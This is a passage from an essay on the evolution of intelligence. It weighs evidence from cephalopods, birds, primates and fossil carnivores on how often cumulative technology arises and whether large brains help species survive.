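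Lineweaver argues against a trend towards human-like intelligence by pointing out that octopuses, after 600 million years of separate evolution, show no sign of being about to build radio telescopes. But he uses the age of the lineage, and octopuses have probably been intelligent for a much shorter time. The nautilus, which kept its outer shell and probably resembles the earliest cephalopods, has a simple ring-shaped brain. The vampire squid, a deep-sea relative of octopuses, has a fairly small, smooth brain. Only some coastal octopuses have brain lobes with complex folds, and the folds seem to have evolved several times.

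Mussini connects the change to the loss of the shell, which left soft animals exposed to fish and other predators and let them move into complicated habitats. The ancestors of today's octopuses and cuttlefish then probably settled on shallow seafloors separately and fairly recently. On this account, cephalopods evolved their most impressive abilities at about the same time as mammals and birds did. The account is weakest in using living species as stand-ins for ancestors. For example, the vampire squid's smooth brain could be an adaptation to the deep sea. But squid and cuttlefish also have smooth brains, which suggests that smoothness came first.

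Cephalopods can also be used to test what drives the evolution of larger brains in animals with hardly any family life. Most are solitary and short-lived, breed once and die, and many eat their own kind. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) begins with a mathematical model of how brains, learning and food supply evolve together. In most versions of the model, animals learn mainly by trial and error and not from each other. For such animals, it predicts larger brains in food-rich habitats, because learning is more useful there, and little or no link between brain size and group living.

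The team registered its predictions in advance, then searched 3,933 papers for information on the 79 species with measured adult brains. The analysis controlled for body length and for how closely species are related. Species living on or near the seafloor had brains 0.58 standard deviations larger than those of open-water species (plausible range 0.08 to 1.07). Species living in shallower water also had larger brains. Schooling species had brains 0.26 standard deviations smaller than those of solitary species, but the plausible range for the difference was −0.60 to 0.17, so there may be no difference.

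The paper's title is stronger than its results. Basava and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether rich habitats favoured larger brains or larger-brained species were better able to move into rich habitats. The 79 species are about a tenth of all living cephalopods, and most are represented by a single measured brain. The social comparison is also narrow because the team classified no octopus as social, so all the schooling species are squid or their close relatives. When the researchers dropped octopuses from the analysis, the plausible range widened to between −0.76 and 0.25, which is consistent with a modest benefit of social life.

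Even so, the habitat result agrees with the findings for carnivores and with the general pattern that ecological explanations apply more widely than social ones. It also shows that a large brain requires neither a long childhood nor a complicated society. A varied environment full of food that is hard to get may be the only thing that clever cephalopods, birds and mammals have in common.

### The shared toolkit

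Lineweaver objects to counting such cases on the grounds that the lineages shared inherited machinery that life elsewhere would lack. Part of his argument is that two groups cannot have converged more than they had previously diverged. For example, life is about 4 billion years old, but the animal groups that evolved eyes "independently" have been separate for only about 500 million years, or 12 percent of that time. For the other 88 percent, their ancestors were the same organisms, evolving the same light-sensitive proteins and genetic controls.

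By the same calculation, the origins of complex cognition look even less independent. The human and dolphin lineages have been separate for 85 million years, about 2 percent of the history of life. The figure is 8 percent for humans and crows, and 15 percent for humans and octopuses.

The 2025 brain studies partly support the idea of a shared toolkit. Birds and mammals share inhibitory neurons, hippocampal cells and DNA switches, which probably made it easier for both to evolve elaborate brains. But the percentage of evolutionary time two lineages shared is a poor measure of how much of the toolkit they shared, because for most of those 4 billion years our ancestors were single cells, which evolved a great deal of chemistry but no brains. It matters more which of the relevant parts existed when the lineages split. The common ancestor of primates and dolphins already had a neocortex. The common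 ancestor of birds and mammals had a pallium but probably not the finished circuits, and that of vertebrates and cephalopods had neurons and perhaps little else.

Separate lineages may end up with similar solutions because of what they inherited, in which case Lineweaver is right and the similarity is not evidence about other planets. They may also do so because few designs work. García-Moreno's example, in Quanta Magazine, is that people in Egypt and South America separately built pyramids because a tower would have fallen down. Physical limits of that kind would apply anywhere. Tosches thinks there are only a limited number of ways to make an intelligent brain, "at least within vertebrates", and that the possibilities are much wider outside them.

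Rueda-Alaña and colleagues offer some support for the pyramid view. They simulated networks that gained neurons at the rates seen in chick and mouse embryos, and both developed similar spontaneous activity. They then shuffled the order in which the stations formed. In both species, the real order scored higher on a measure of network structure than the shuffled ones. This is only a hint that the demands of the task shaped both circuits, since the simulated neurons connected at random and the result depends on the measure chosen.

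Cephalopods are better evidence, because their brains have a very different layout from ours and still support puzzle solving and tool use. If the common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates had no brain, then brains evolved at least twice among animals, and complex cognition followed both times. That would weaken another of Lineweaver's arguments, that heads are a one-time accident because only the animal branch has them on a family tree of all life with about 60 branches. He admits that the first animals with heads may have prevented others from evolving.

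Animals themselves, however, evolved only once. Mussini limits the claim to planets that have animals, meaning large, mobile organisms that feed on others. On this argument, the size and movement of such organisms would create new habitats and ways of life wherever they evolved, and some of their descendants would eventually become clever. For those planets, Lineweaver's objection reduces the number of cases from eight to about two, the vertebrates and the cephalopods, and the vertebrates include us. Crows and octopuses are no guide to planets whose life never got beyond single cells.

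## Why only one lineage built cumulative technology

Of the eight lineages with complex cognition, only the apes have produced a technological species. Most researchers look for the explanation in culture more than in raw intelligence. Culture means behaviour that members of a group learn from one another. Many animals have it, as the local tool traditions of chimpanzees and crows show.

### Traditions that improve

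Cumulative culture also needs what *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* calls the ratchet effect. Each generation keeps the innovations it learned and adds to them by chaining steps together, recombining them or putting an old tool to a new use. After enough generations, people have skills that none of them could have invented alone. Animal traditions can last a long time, but according to *The transition from animal to human culture* they generally do not improve or grow more complex.

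There are some exceptions. Humpback whale songs change, spread between groups and become more complex over time, according to ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024). Mussini notes that some local crow tool designs look like stepwise changes to an older design, and that differences in habitat do not fully explain them.

The best evidence comes from chimpanzees. *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture* (2024) compared genetic markers of recent migration from all four subspecies with a map of which groups shared which behaviours. Simple behaviours showed no link with migration, but the most complex ones did, Scientific American reports, and the migrants were mainly females. Where one site had a complex toolset and another had a simpler version, genetic evidence showed that females had once moved between them, according to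 the University of Zurich. This suggests that chimpanzees built the complex toolsets by adding to simple ones, but the evidence is a correlation, as nobody has watched a toolset grow over generations.

These findings have changed what researchers think is special about humans. Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, conclude that other animals also accumulate culture and copy accurately, and that human culture stands out because it can keep expanding. Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, offers a reason. People can improve a technique without changing the physical effect it relies on, as when they carve a better-shaped spear, or they can exploit a new effect, as when they harden the spear's tip in a fire. The first kind of improvement eventually runs out, but each new effect makes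 further improvements possible. From here on, "cumulative culture" means only this open-ended kind.

### The case for a fluke

The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson argued in his 1964 essay "The Nonprevalence of Humanoids" that we should not expect to find humanlike beings on other planets. In Lineweaver's summary, humans are the quirky result of one particular history, and evolution has never produced the same species twice.

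Stephen Jay Gould, another American palaeontologist, made a similar argument. He imagined rewinding the history of life to the time when the main animal groups first appeared, more than 500 million years ago, and letting it run again with small changes. Rocks of that age hold many strange animals that left no descendants, and Gould thought no one looking at them would have predicted that the vertebrates would succeed.

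Both arguments are about particular species or groups, whereas Sagan would have accepted any creature that could build a radio telescope. Gould's rerun might have had no vertebrates and still produced clever animals, since octopuses are clever invertebrates. Lineweaver objects that Sagan's "functional equivalent of humans" is a group with only one known member, and that biologists rightly distrust such groups. But a group can seem to have only one member because the others are hard to find. Biologists long thought that a complex cell had only once captured a photosynthetic bacterium and turned it into a permanent part of itself, the ancestor of the chloroplasts in plants and algae. Then they recognized that the amoeba *Paulinella*, which has three known photosynthetic species, had done much the same thing separately, only 90 to 140 million years ago.

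In *Contingency and Convergence*, the philosopher Rachell Powell argues that evolution produces complex brains and humanlike mental abilities in a fairly law-like way, so they should be common in the universe, but that the parts of human cognition behind cumulative culture were an accident and are probably very rare. In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Powell said that people tend to treat an animal's traits as a bundle, expecting anything with an octopus's body or an upright posture to be intelligent too. Evolution may repeat some of those traits and not others. No trait is always an advantage, and an animal with an easy food source may do best by grazing and having little intelligence.

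Lineweaver points out that dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years without building a radio telescope. His other example, octopuses, is much weaker because their intelligence is probably recent. He also admits that an animal living underwater without hands may be unable to build a telescope, or uninterested in doing so, however large its brain. Dolphins are good evidence that a large brain is not enough to produce technology, but we cannot infer from them how often a clever land animal with hands would develop it.

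### Separate land masses

Lineweaver argues that if humanlike intelligence were so useful, it should have evolved separately on different continents. Isolated continents and islands are the nearest thing to the rerun of evolution that Gould imagined. Nautilus' *Why Hasn't Evolution Made Another Platypus?* describes New Zealand as a hint of what might have happened if mammals had died out with the dinosaurs, and Madagascar, with its lemurs, as a hint of primate evolution without monkeys and apes. New Zealand produced a clever tool user, the kea, but Madagascar's lemurs never evolved brains as large for their bodies as monkeys'.

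Neither island is a fair test of how often technology evolves. Both are small, and clever animals may be less likely to evolve where there are fewer lineages. South America is a better test. Its monkeys split from those of Africa and Asia more than 36 million years ago and evolved large brains independently. Spider monkeys developed complicated societies, and capuchins use stone tools on the ground in dry, open country, carrying the stones on two legs. These monkeys had no hominin competitors until people arrived within the last few tens of thousands of years, but they did not develop cumulative culture.

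Clever monkeys in South America did not develop cumulative technology in about 20 million years, which is evidence that such animals do not reliably do so in that time. The evolution of humans in Africa does not offset this evidence, because we would find ourselves in a technological lineage however rare such lineages are (an observer selection effect). The South American result is consistent with both a step that usually takes 100 million years and one that almost never happens.

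### How far hominins had to go

Mussini argues that the step to cumulative technology was not especially hard. Hominins split from the chimpanzee line less than 10 million years ago, and the first of them probably had no abilities that living monkeys and apes lack. That is quick compared with the hundreds of millions to billions of years between the transitions that produced complex cells and animals.

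Many proposed causes of human brain growth, such as toolmaking, eating meat and living in large groups, also occur in other animals. Stone technology may have been easy to start. Monkeys that pound stones accidentally produce sharp flakes almost indistinguishable from some of the supposed cutting tools of more than 2.6 million years ago. Early hominins may have started by using such by-products, and more than one lineage may have done so.

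Neanderthals are the strongest part of the case. They made tools from several materials in many steps, worked bone, used fire and wore ornaments, and they may have carved decorative patterns. Some evidence suggests that their techniques accumulated over time. Until our species spread out of Africa, its tools and habits were not fundamentally different from theirs. Art that depicts animals and people became widespread only about 40,000 years ago, and nobody has found any that is certainly Neanderthal. Still, whatever separated the two species took at most several hundred thousand years to evolve.

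Neanderthals were not an independent test of how often cumulative technology evolves, because the ancestor they shared with us already had a large brain, stone tools and probably much of the ability to learn from others. If that ancestor had the beginnings of cumulative culture, the two species count as one origin. The success of both lines shows that the remaining steps were fairly easy, but not how often other animals would reach that ancestor's level.

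### Does a fast step mean an easy one?

Hominins made the change in 10 million years or less, which shows that it can be quick for a lineage that completes it. We can't infer from this how likely the change was, or how many other lineages could have started it but did not, because only people descended from a successful lineage can ask how long success took.

It is better to count from when animals with the necessary abilities first appeared. By Mussini's estimate this was 100 million years ago or less, and Earth may stay habitable for animals for about another 1,200 million years. Humans therefore appeared in the first 100 million years of a window of about 1,300 million.

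If the step to cumulative technology is so unlikely that it never happens on most planets, then on the few where it does, it is about equally likely to come at any point in the 1,300-million-year window. The chance that it comes in the first 100 million years is then 100/1,300, or about 8 percent. If the average wait is instead 100 million years, counting all clever lineages together, that chance is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63 percent. Such an early date is therefore about eight times as likely if the step is fairly easy. This means our date of arrival helps us choose between the two cases, although our existence alone does not.

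This is decent evidence against an extremely improbable step, but its strength depends on the length of the window. If something usually ended the opportunity after 200 million years, the figures would be 50 and 73 percent, and the date would hardly matter. The calculation also assumes that the chance of success stays constant. If lineages tend to succeed early or not at all, we would expect any success to come quickly, even if the step were hard.

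### Pre-emption

Humans may also be the only lineage with cumulative technology because the first to develop it kept others from doing so. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) use this idea in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* to question whether evolutionary events that happened only once were improbable. Organisms that already have an innovation can occupy all the available space and prevent others from evolving it. Bacteria, for example, evolved ways to live on light at least twice, once with chlorophyll and once with a different pigment. The two systems have opposite strengths, so neither has displaced the other, but each probably blocks newcomers of its own kind. A successful group can also destroy the conditions that allowed it to evolve. Photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen, which made it impossible for life to start again from simple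 chemicals.

If pre-emption applies to humans, humanlike intelligence may have evolved several times among hominins, or even among primates generally, before our species drove the others to extinction. Researchers still dispute whether modern humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction.

Pre-emption by humans is a good explanation for why there is no second technological species today, but it does little to explain why none evolved before humans. Dolphins, crows and parrots had millions of years before any hominin made a stone tool, and South America's monkeys lived without hominins until very recently. Even without pre-emption, the first technological species would probably find itself alone. Humans have been capable of complex technology for perhaps 100,000 years, so there would not yet have been time for a second one unless such species arise more than once every 100,000 years on average.

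### Earlier civilizations in the rocks

Humans might also not have been first. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt and the astrophysicist Adam Frank raised this possibility, which they called the Silurian hypothesis. Mills and colleagues, who include Frank, say that chemical traces, fossils and artefacts from a civilization hundreds of millions of years old might have vanished or be hard to distinguish from the results of natural processes. They also cite oxygen levels as a reason to rule out the oldest cases, since an open fire needs at least 88 percent of today's level, which the air did not reliably reach until 400 to 420 million years ago.

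For later periods, Mussini uses an indirect test. A single species can easily leave no fossils, but the record is fairly complete at the level of families, so the relatives of a technological species should have left some. No fossil family from before the groups that contain today's clever animals has the necessary combination of traits. Mammal skulls from the Paleocene show unusually small brains, which counts against Frank's speculation about a civilization of early mammals at that time. There are also much simpler explanations for an arrangement of ichthyosaur bones that one palaeontologist proposed was art made by an intelligent giant octopus.

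The test assumes that brain size and shape are a reasonable guide to intelligence. That assumption is doubtful for small birdlike animals, and the test is useless for soft-bodied ones such as octopuses. Its result makes an earlier civilization on land very unlikely but does not completely rule one out.

### Missing ingredients

If other clever animals had the time and no competitor, they may have lacked something that hominins had. Life on land is an obvious candidate. Animals cannot light fires underwater, and pottery and metalworking require fire. This could be enough to rule out whales, dolphins and octopuses, but it does not explain why crows, parrots, elephants and monkeys did not build cumulative technology.

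Hands matter less than they seem to. Crows and cockatoos make tools with their beaks, and elephants can handle unfamiliar objects with their trunks. None of these animals has developed much technology, but monkeys and chimpanzees have hands and have not developed much more.

The chimpanzee study proposes that movement between groups increased in the genus *Homo* until people came to depend on exchanging ideas, and that chimpanzee culture stayed simple because chimpanzee groups had too little contact. This would fit the known facts about both species. Testing it on other animals would need data on migration and tools for species such as capuchins.

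Language is the most popular explanation for why only humans built cumulative technology, but there is no agreed explanation. Learning from others cannot be sufficient by itself, because many species do it without accumulating improvements over generations. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) raises the possibility that humans did not need to be vastly better communicators than other species. Passing on slightly more knowledge in each generation might produce a large advantage over many generations.

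Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, argue that symbolic language was an unusual kind of bottleneck, which they compare with the origin of the genetic code. A code and the ability to interpret it have to arise together, because neither is useful without the other. They also have to sustain each other, as when genes encode the machinery that reads genes and people use language to teach language.

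The team describes the difficulty as a game between speakers and listeners. Speakers would find it easiest to use one word for everything, while listeners would find it easiest if every object had its own word. A population may move toward a shared compromise, but errors and rival conventions can push it away. The compromise may be a saddle point, like a mountain pass. A ball rolling along the ridge reaches the pass only if it stays almost exactly on the crest, and otherwise it slides into a valley. Animals that end up away from the compromise have a stable way of communicating and little reason to change it. Honeybees, for example, tell one another where food is by dancing, but they cannot put one message inside another, and the dance leaves no record that later bees could improve.

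On this view, human ancestors crossed the pass quickly because a slow crossing would have failed, so the early date of human technology would not be evidence of an easy step. Prokopenko and colleagues do not estimate how narrow the pass is, and the games are analogies that nobody has fitted to data on real hominins. They say that recent discoveries of structured communication in birds and whales are consistent with their hypothesis, because many lineages may approach the pass and then fall away, but the discoveries would be just as consistent with language evolving gradually. Human languages seem to strike a nearly optimal balance between the effort of speaking and the effort of understanding. The team expects that no animal system does, which can be tested.

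All these proposals share a weakness, which is that only one lineage succeeded and humans differ from other animals in many ways, so any uniquely human trait can look like the cause. Mills and colleagues add that nearly every ability that seems necessary for technology, including tool use, teaching by example and abstraction, exists in some other lineage. Hominins may have been unusual in combining these abilities.

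### Counting the failures

A rough calculation illustrates how much we can learn from the other lineages' failures, though its result is not an estimate. It leaves out the apes, because no one could do this calculation unless our own lineage had succeeded, and the cephalopods, because the date of their intelligence is very uncertain. The table lists how long each of the remaining six lineages has had complex cognition.

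| Lineage | Age used (million years) | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Parrots | 35 | less if keas and cockatoos became clever separately |
| New World monkeys | 27 | a maximum |
| Dolphins and their relatives | 20 | upper end of 15–20; 35 if all living whales count |
| Old World monkeys | 18 | a maximum |
| Crows | 15 | a maximum |
| Elephants | 8 | could be up to 30 |

The ages add up to about 120 million lineage-years (123 before rounding), and none of the lineages produced a technological species in that time. If each lineage has the same constant chance r of doing so per million years, the probability of no success is e^(−120r), which falls to 5 percent when 120r is about 3. At 95 percent confidence, r could therefore be anywhere from almost zero to 3/120, or 0.025. At the top of that range, the six lineages together would produce a technological species about once every 7 million years.

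The ages affect the upper limit only modestly. Most are maximums, and if the lineages have been clever for half as long, the limit doubles to 0.05, or one success every 3 million years or so. Using the longer dates for whales and elephants gives a total of 160 million lineage-years and a limit of one success about every 9 million years. Dropping dolphins because they live in water changes little. The choice of unit matters more. Parrots count as one lineage here, but there are hundreds of parrot species, and the limit would be far lower if each were a separate chance of success.

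Dolphins alone are weaker evidence than Lineweaver suggests. By the same method, 20 million years in which one lineage did not become technological rule out only average waits shorter than about 7 million years. Mussini suggests that, if the human lineage is any guide, living whales, crows, parrots, apes and monkeys could all in principle become technological within tens of millions of years, but even at the upper limit of 0.025 per million years, each would have only about a 22 percent chance of doing so in the next 10 million years.

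The failures are also compatible with the "fairly easy" case above, in which a technological species appears somewhere on Earth about once every 100 million years. Spread over eight lineages, that is 0.00125 per lineage per million years, a twentieth of the upper limit. At that rate, the chance that all six would have failed by now is about 86 percent.

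## Did large-brained species survive longer?

A clever lineage can produce a technological species only while it survives. Larger brains helped female guppies survive predators, and young primates survive better in larger-brained species, but a trait can help individuals without helping their species last. Biologists also measure survival at three higher levels. They track whether a population's numbers hold steady in one place and how long a species lasts from origin to extinction. For larger groups, such as the crows or the carnivores, they use the diversification rate, which is the rate at which species form minus the rate at which they go extinct.

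### A gain at one level can vanish at the next

Suppose that each species in group A has a 10 percent chance of going extinct per million years and a 12 percent chance of producing a new species, while in group B the figures are 15 and 20 percent. Species in group A last 10 million years on average, and those in group B only 6.7 million. But B's diversification rate, the rate of new species minus the rate of extinction, is 0.05 per million years, and A's is only 0.02. Over 20 million years, ten species of A would become about 15, and ten species of B would become about 27.

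The dog family may be a real case. Several of its branches separately evolved large species that ate almost nothing but meat. *Iterative evolution of large-bodied hypercarnivory in canids benefits species but not clades* (a clade is an ancestor and all its descendants) compared the species that died out with those that survived in 17 time intervals. Large meat-eaters were no more likely to die out than other dogs except at the end of the last ice age, when the dire wolf and two others disappeared from North America. As the title says, being a large meat-eater benefited species but not their clades.

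A larger brain can help animals avoid danger, but it can also make their populations smaller. The British Ecological Society's *Survival of the thickest* reports that mammals with larger brains tend to live at lower densities, especially primates and meat-eaters. Barbary macaques and siamangs (a kind of gibbon) both weigh about 11 kg and have the same diet. The macaque has a 95 g brain and lives at 36 animals per square kilometre, while the siamang has a 123 g brain and lives at 14. A forest with room for 1,000 macaques would hold about 390 siamangs. Small populations are more likely to die out by chance, so siamangs would have to be better at avoiding danger to be as likely to survive as macaques.

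### Carnivores over 40 million years

The most direct evidence on how long species last comes from the biologist Eric Abelson, who studied 224 species of carnivore that lived between 40 million and 12,000 years ago, from a bear dog that died out more than 33 million years ago to living wolves. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores*, species with larger brains for their body size were much less likely to die out in any given period.

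Abelson (2012), in *Relative brain size as a predictor for mammalian extinction vulnerability*, described early results from a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard tool for studying survival. The hazard is the risk that a species dies out in the next short interval, given that it has lasted until then. With a term that lets the effect of brain size depend on body size, the model is

hazard = h(t) × exp(b × brain + c × body + d × brain × body)

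where h(t) is a background risk that applies to every species, and the computer estimates b, c and d from the data. One extra unit of relative brain size multiplies the hazard by exp(b + d × body), which is called the hazard ratio. A ratio of 0.5, for example, would mean half the risk. If b is negative and d is positive, a larger brain protects small animals most, and the protection shrinks to nothing as bodies get larger.

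In his 2013 dissertation, *Wildlife behavior, relative encephalization and extinction*, Abelson found that larger bodies raised the risk of extinction, larger brains lowered it, and brain size mattered most in small species. In the later study, doubling the brain size of a weasel-sized animal considerably reduced its odds of extinction, but made little difference in the largest 10 percent of species. An early analysis of 229 species put the limit for this benefit lower, at about 10 kg, according to Scientific American's *Mostly the Big-Brained Survive* (2012). Above that weight, the drawbacks of a large body, such as late breeding, few young and a need for large territories, seemed to outweigh any benefit from the brain.

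This limit matters because apes, dolphins and elephants are all large. The carnivore result is better evidence about animals the size of crows and parrots than about apes, but carnivores are mammals, so it is only indirect evidence about birds.

A hazard model also compares extinction risk over equal stretches of time. This matters because carnivore brains grew over this period, so recent species have larger brains on average and have had less time to die out. A simple count of survivors would therefore make large brains look protective even if they had no effect. The model can also include living species, whose final duration is unknown.

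The analysis cannot correct for every gap in the fossil record. Common and widespread species leave more fossils, so they seem to last longer than rare ones. Larger-brained carnivores tend to have smaller geographic ranges today, and Michaud and colleagues suggest that a large brain's energy needs make it harder to colonize new places. If the same was true in the past, large-brained species would have left fewer fossils and seemed to last for less time than they did, so the record would understate any survival benefit of large brains.

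### The extinctions of the last ice age

Between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, many of the largest land mammals died out. Researchers usually attribute these extinctions to human hunting, rapid climate change or both. In *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction*, Jacob Dembitzer and colleagues compared 50 of the extinct species with 291 living ones, using skull casts and body masses from 3,616 specimens. They excluded mammals under 1.4 kg and those on small islands, because living there affects both brain size and extinction.

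Living mammal species had larger brains than extinct species of the same body size, but the size of the difference depended on how the team accounted for ancestry. The difference was 83 percent when the team fitted one line relating brain size to body size across all mammals, 53 percent when each order had its own intercept, and 14 percent when the team used the full family tree. Most of the difference is therefore between major branches of mammals rather than between close relatives.

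The researchers then compared models for predicting which species had died out. They used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which gives lower scores to models that fit the data better but adds 2 points for each quantity a model has to estimate. A model with body mass and ancestry scored 178. Adding brain size lowered the score to 136, a very large improvement for one extra variable.

The model's coefficients were 10.49 for body mass and −10.73 for brain size, both on logarithmic scales. They are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, so the predicted risk depends almost entirely on the ratio of brain size to body mass. A mammal species with twice the body mass of another usually has a brain only about 60 percent larger, and its predicted odds of extinction are nearly three times as high. At a given body mass, a brain 14 percent larger cuts the predicted odds almost in half.

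Such strong effects are partly due to which animals are in the sample. Nearly all the giant species in small-brained orders died out, while some very large elephants and carnivores survived.

| Group | Largest extinct species in the data | Largest living species in the data | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroos, wombats and relatives | *Diprotodon*, 1 tonne | red kangaroo, 45 kg | 22 |
| Sloths and anteaters | *Lestodon*, 4.6 tonnes | giant anteater, 24 kg | 192 |
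| Armadillos and relatives | *Glyptodon*, 1.5 tonnes | six-banded armadillo, 7 kg | 214 |
| Elephants and relatives | *Palaeoloxodon antiquus*, 11 tonnes | African elephant, 3.9 tonnes | 2.8 |
| Carnivores | short-faced bear, 720 kg | polar bear, 211 kg | 3.4 |

The small-brained groups in this table lived mainly in South America and Australia, where people arrived late and the animals had never met human hunters. The surviving elephants live in Africa and Asia, where their ancestors had lived alongside hominins for more than a million years. Ground sloths may have died out because of their small brains, or just because of where they lived. The models included body size, brain size, order and ancestry, but not continent, so they cannot separate these explanations.

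The team also fitted straight lines between brain and body size, which makes very large species look small-brained. The extinct species in this study weighed up to 11 tonnes and the living ones no more than 3.9, so the bias would exaggerate the survivors' advantage. The 14 percent figure is the safest of the three because it depends least on comparing distantly related groups, though it also relies on a straight-line fit.

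Dembitzer and colleagues also found that brains had not evolved faster in the survivors than in the extinct species. The survivors therefore probably already had larger brains, which had evolved for reasons other than the ice age or hunters.

### Large brains and endangerment today

Studies of living mammals find that species with larger brains for their size are now in more danger of extinction. Abelson measured more than 1,650 museum specimens from 160 land species in the Americas and compared their relative brain size with their status on the Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) ranking of species by extinction risk. *Big-brained mammals more likely to go extinct, study says* (2016) reports that larger-brained species were more often endangered, both in this group and in a second set of more than 600 species from around the world. The effect was strongest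 in small animals, according to the abstract of the study, *Brain size is correlated with endangerment status in mammals*. Brain size had little effect in the largest quarter of species, according to Abelson's project report on the grants website Grantome.

This result reversed during the project. In 2012 Scientific American reported Abelson's finding that, among 147 North American mammals, large-brained species under 10 kg were less likely to be on the Red List. That August, Abelson reported a result in the same direction for more than 160 species from the Americas. In his 2013 dissertation, larger-brained species were more endangered. The 2012 results were preliminary, but the reversal suggests that the finding depends on the choice of species and methods. About a quarter of mammal species are threatened. If the same share held in a sample of 160, the result would depend on only about 40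 threatened species.

In *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016) used path analysis on a larger sample, 474 species from 21 orders, to try to explain why brain size and extinction risk might be linked. Path analysis starts with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, for example from brain size to weaning age and from weaning age to extinction risk. Each diagram implies that certain variables should be unrelated once others are held constant. If brain size affects risk only by delaying weaning, then brain size should not predict risk among species that wean at the same age.

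The team tested each of these predictions with a regression that allowed for ancestry. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least that strong if the prediction is true. They combined the p-values into one score:

C = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln pₖ)

A high C means that the data contradict the diagram. To rank the diagrams they used a version of AIC adapted to this score.

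They tried 36 diagrams. The best one scored at least 57 points better than those in which only body size affected breeding and population density, and at least 15 points better than those in which only brain size affected them. In the best diagram, a larger brain lengthened pregnancy, delayed weaning and reduced the number of young in a litter. Long pregnancy, late weaning and low population density raised the risk of extinction. The team found no direct effect of brain size on risk. The IUCN had listed 21 of the species because their populations were small, which could have made the link between density and risk circular, but the results stayed the same when the team left those species out.

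The evidence that brain mass has no direct effect is weak. A separate regression estimated the direct effect at 0.41, where a positive number means more danger, with a plausible range from −1.07 to 2.11. The data are therefore compatible with a large brain being directly harmful, directly protective or neither. The indirect effect is much clearer, with plausible ranges of 0.08 to 1.05 for pregnancy and 0.16 to 0.81 for weaning.

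The team also analysed 105 carnivores, 94 primates and 60 even-toed hoofed mammals separately, and the indirect effect appeared in all three groups. In primates, larger brains were also directly associated with greater extinction risk, even after the analysis accounted for breeding and population density. This does not necessarily mean that intelligence itself is harmful. The analysis did not include hunting or forest loss, so the same result would appear if people hunt larger-brained primates more heavily or clear more of their forests.

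Slow breeding is dangerous because even small losses can exceed a population's growth. If a population can grow by at most 2 percent a year and hunters take 3 percent, it shrinks by at least 1 percent a year and halves within about 70 years. A population that can grow by 20 percent a year would replace the same losses. Intelligence helps a slow-breeding species only if it reduces the share that hunters kill, and even a large reduction may not be enough.

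### Birds

Larger brains seem to harm birds less. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues suggest this is because, in species whose chicks hatch helpless, other adults help the mother feed them, so a larger brain does not reduce the number of young. They also summarize several studies in which larger brains helped populations. Susanne Shultz and colleagues found in 2005 that larger-brained British birds were less likely to decline. Daniel Sol and colleagues found that larger-brained birds had lower death rates and were more likely to establish themselves where people had introduced them. Larger-brained mammals, amphibians and reptiles also did better after introduction.

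Species introductions are a useful test because the animals face a new environment all at once, although people choose which species to move and often choose hardy ones. Researchers also measure success over years or decades, which is weak evidence of whether a species will last for millions of years.

The evidence on extinction risk is more mixed. In 2003 Nicolakakis, Sol and Lefebvre reported that behavioural flexibility predicted how many species a group of birds contained, but not their risk of extinction. *Behavioural plasticity is associated with reduced extinction risk in birds* (Ducatez, Sol and colleagues, 2020) covered 8,645 species and used Lefebvre's method of counting reported innovations, drawing on 204 journals from 1960 to 2018. Species with more reported innovations were less likely to be at risk, even after the researchers allowed for body size, breeding, diet, habitat and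 migration. The result held when they left out species that the IUCN lists only because of their small range.

Innovative bird species were also more likely to have stable or growing populations, according to McGill Reporter's *Innovative birds are less vulnerable to extinction*. But they were better protected only against habitat change, not against invasive species or overhunting. In McGill University's version of the article, Sol explains that the most innovative species have longer generations, which makes them more vulnerable to hunting.

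The study measured innovation, not brain size, and the two are only loosely related. Rarity could also lead to fewer reported innovations, because birdwatchers have fewer chances to see a rare bird do something new. Correcting for how much researchers have studied each species reduces this problem but may not remove it. Rarity is a weaker explanation for the difference between threats. If it were the only cause, species threatened by hunting should also have few reported innovations.

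Birds can also cope with harsh environments without a large brain. In *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*, Fristoe and Botero (2019) studied 2,062 species and found two kinds of successful bird in places with extreme and unpredictable winters. Some had large brains, which help with planning and finding new foods. Others had small brains and large bodies, and ate food that is hard to digest but easy to find. Grouse, for example, can live through a winter on conifer needles.

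### Do larger brains produce more species?

Larger brains could increase the number of species in a group without making any of them last longer. *Larger brains spur species diversification in birds* (Sayol, Lapiedra and colleagues, 2019) found that lineages with larger brains for their body size had diversified faster. In the best-fitting model, this was mainly because they formed new species more often, not because they lost fewer. This matches the 2003 result, in which flexible groups had more species but no lower risk of extinction.

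Flexible birds may form new species more often because they settle in new places and try new foods. Populations in different places can then evolve apart. The genus *Corvus*, which contains ravens and typical crows, fits this account. It arose about 10 million years ago and spread around the world. *Niche expansion and adaptive divergence in the global radiation of crows* reports that larger bodies, longer wings and larger relative brains all appeared with the origin of the genus and lasted through its early burst of new species. Because all three changed together, and long wings alone would help a bird reach new continents, no one can tell how much the brain contributed.

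One step in this argument is that clever birds keep finding new foods, so their beaks should evolve faster to handle them. But *Analyzing Disparity and Rates of Morphological Evolution with Model-Based Phylogenetic Comparative Methods* examined beak shape in 645 bird species and found that relative brain size had little effect on how fast it changed. Absolute brain size had some effect on some aspects of shape, but the models never explained more than a few percent of the variation.

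Michaud and colleagues found no such link in carnivores, where geographic range had no effect on diversification either. Birds and carnivores may truly differ, since birds can fly to islands and new continents. But when rates are estimated from living species, it is also hard to tell a high rate of species formation from a low rate of extinction, because both leave many living species. The evidence that large brains speed up species formation in birds is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do not reduce extinction.

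### Why the fossil and modern results differ

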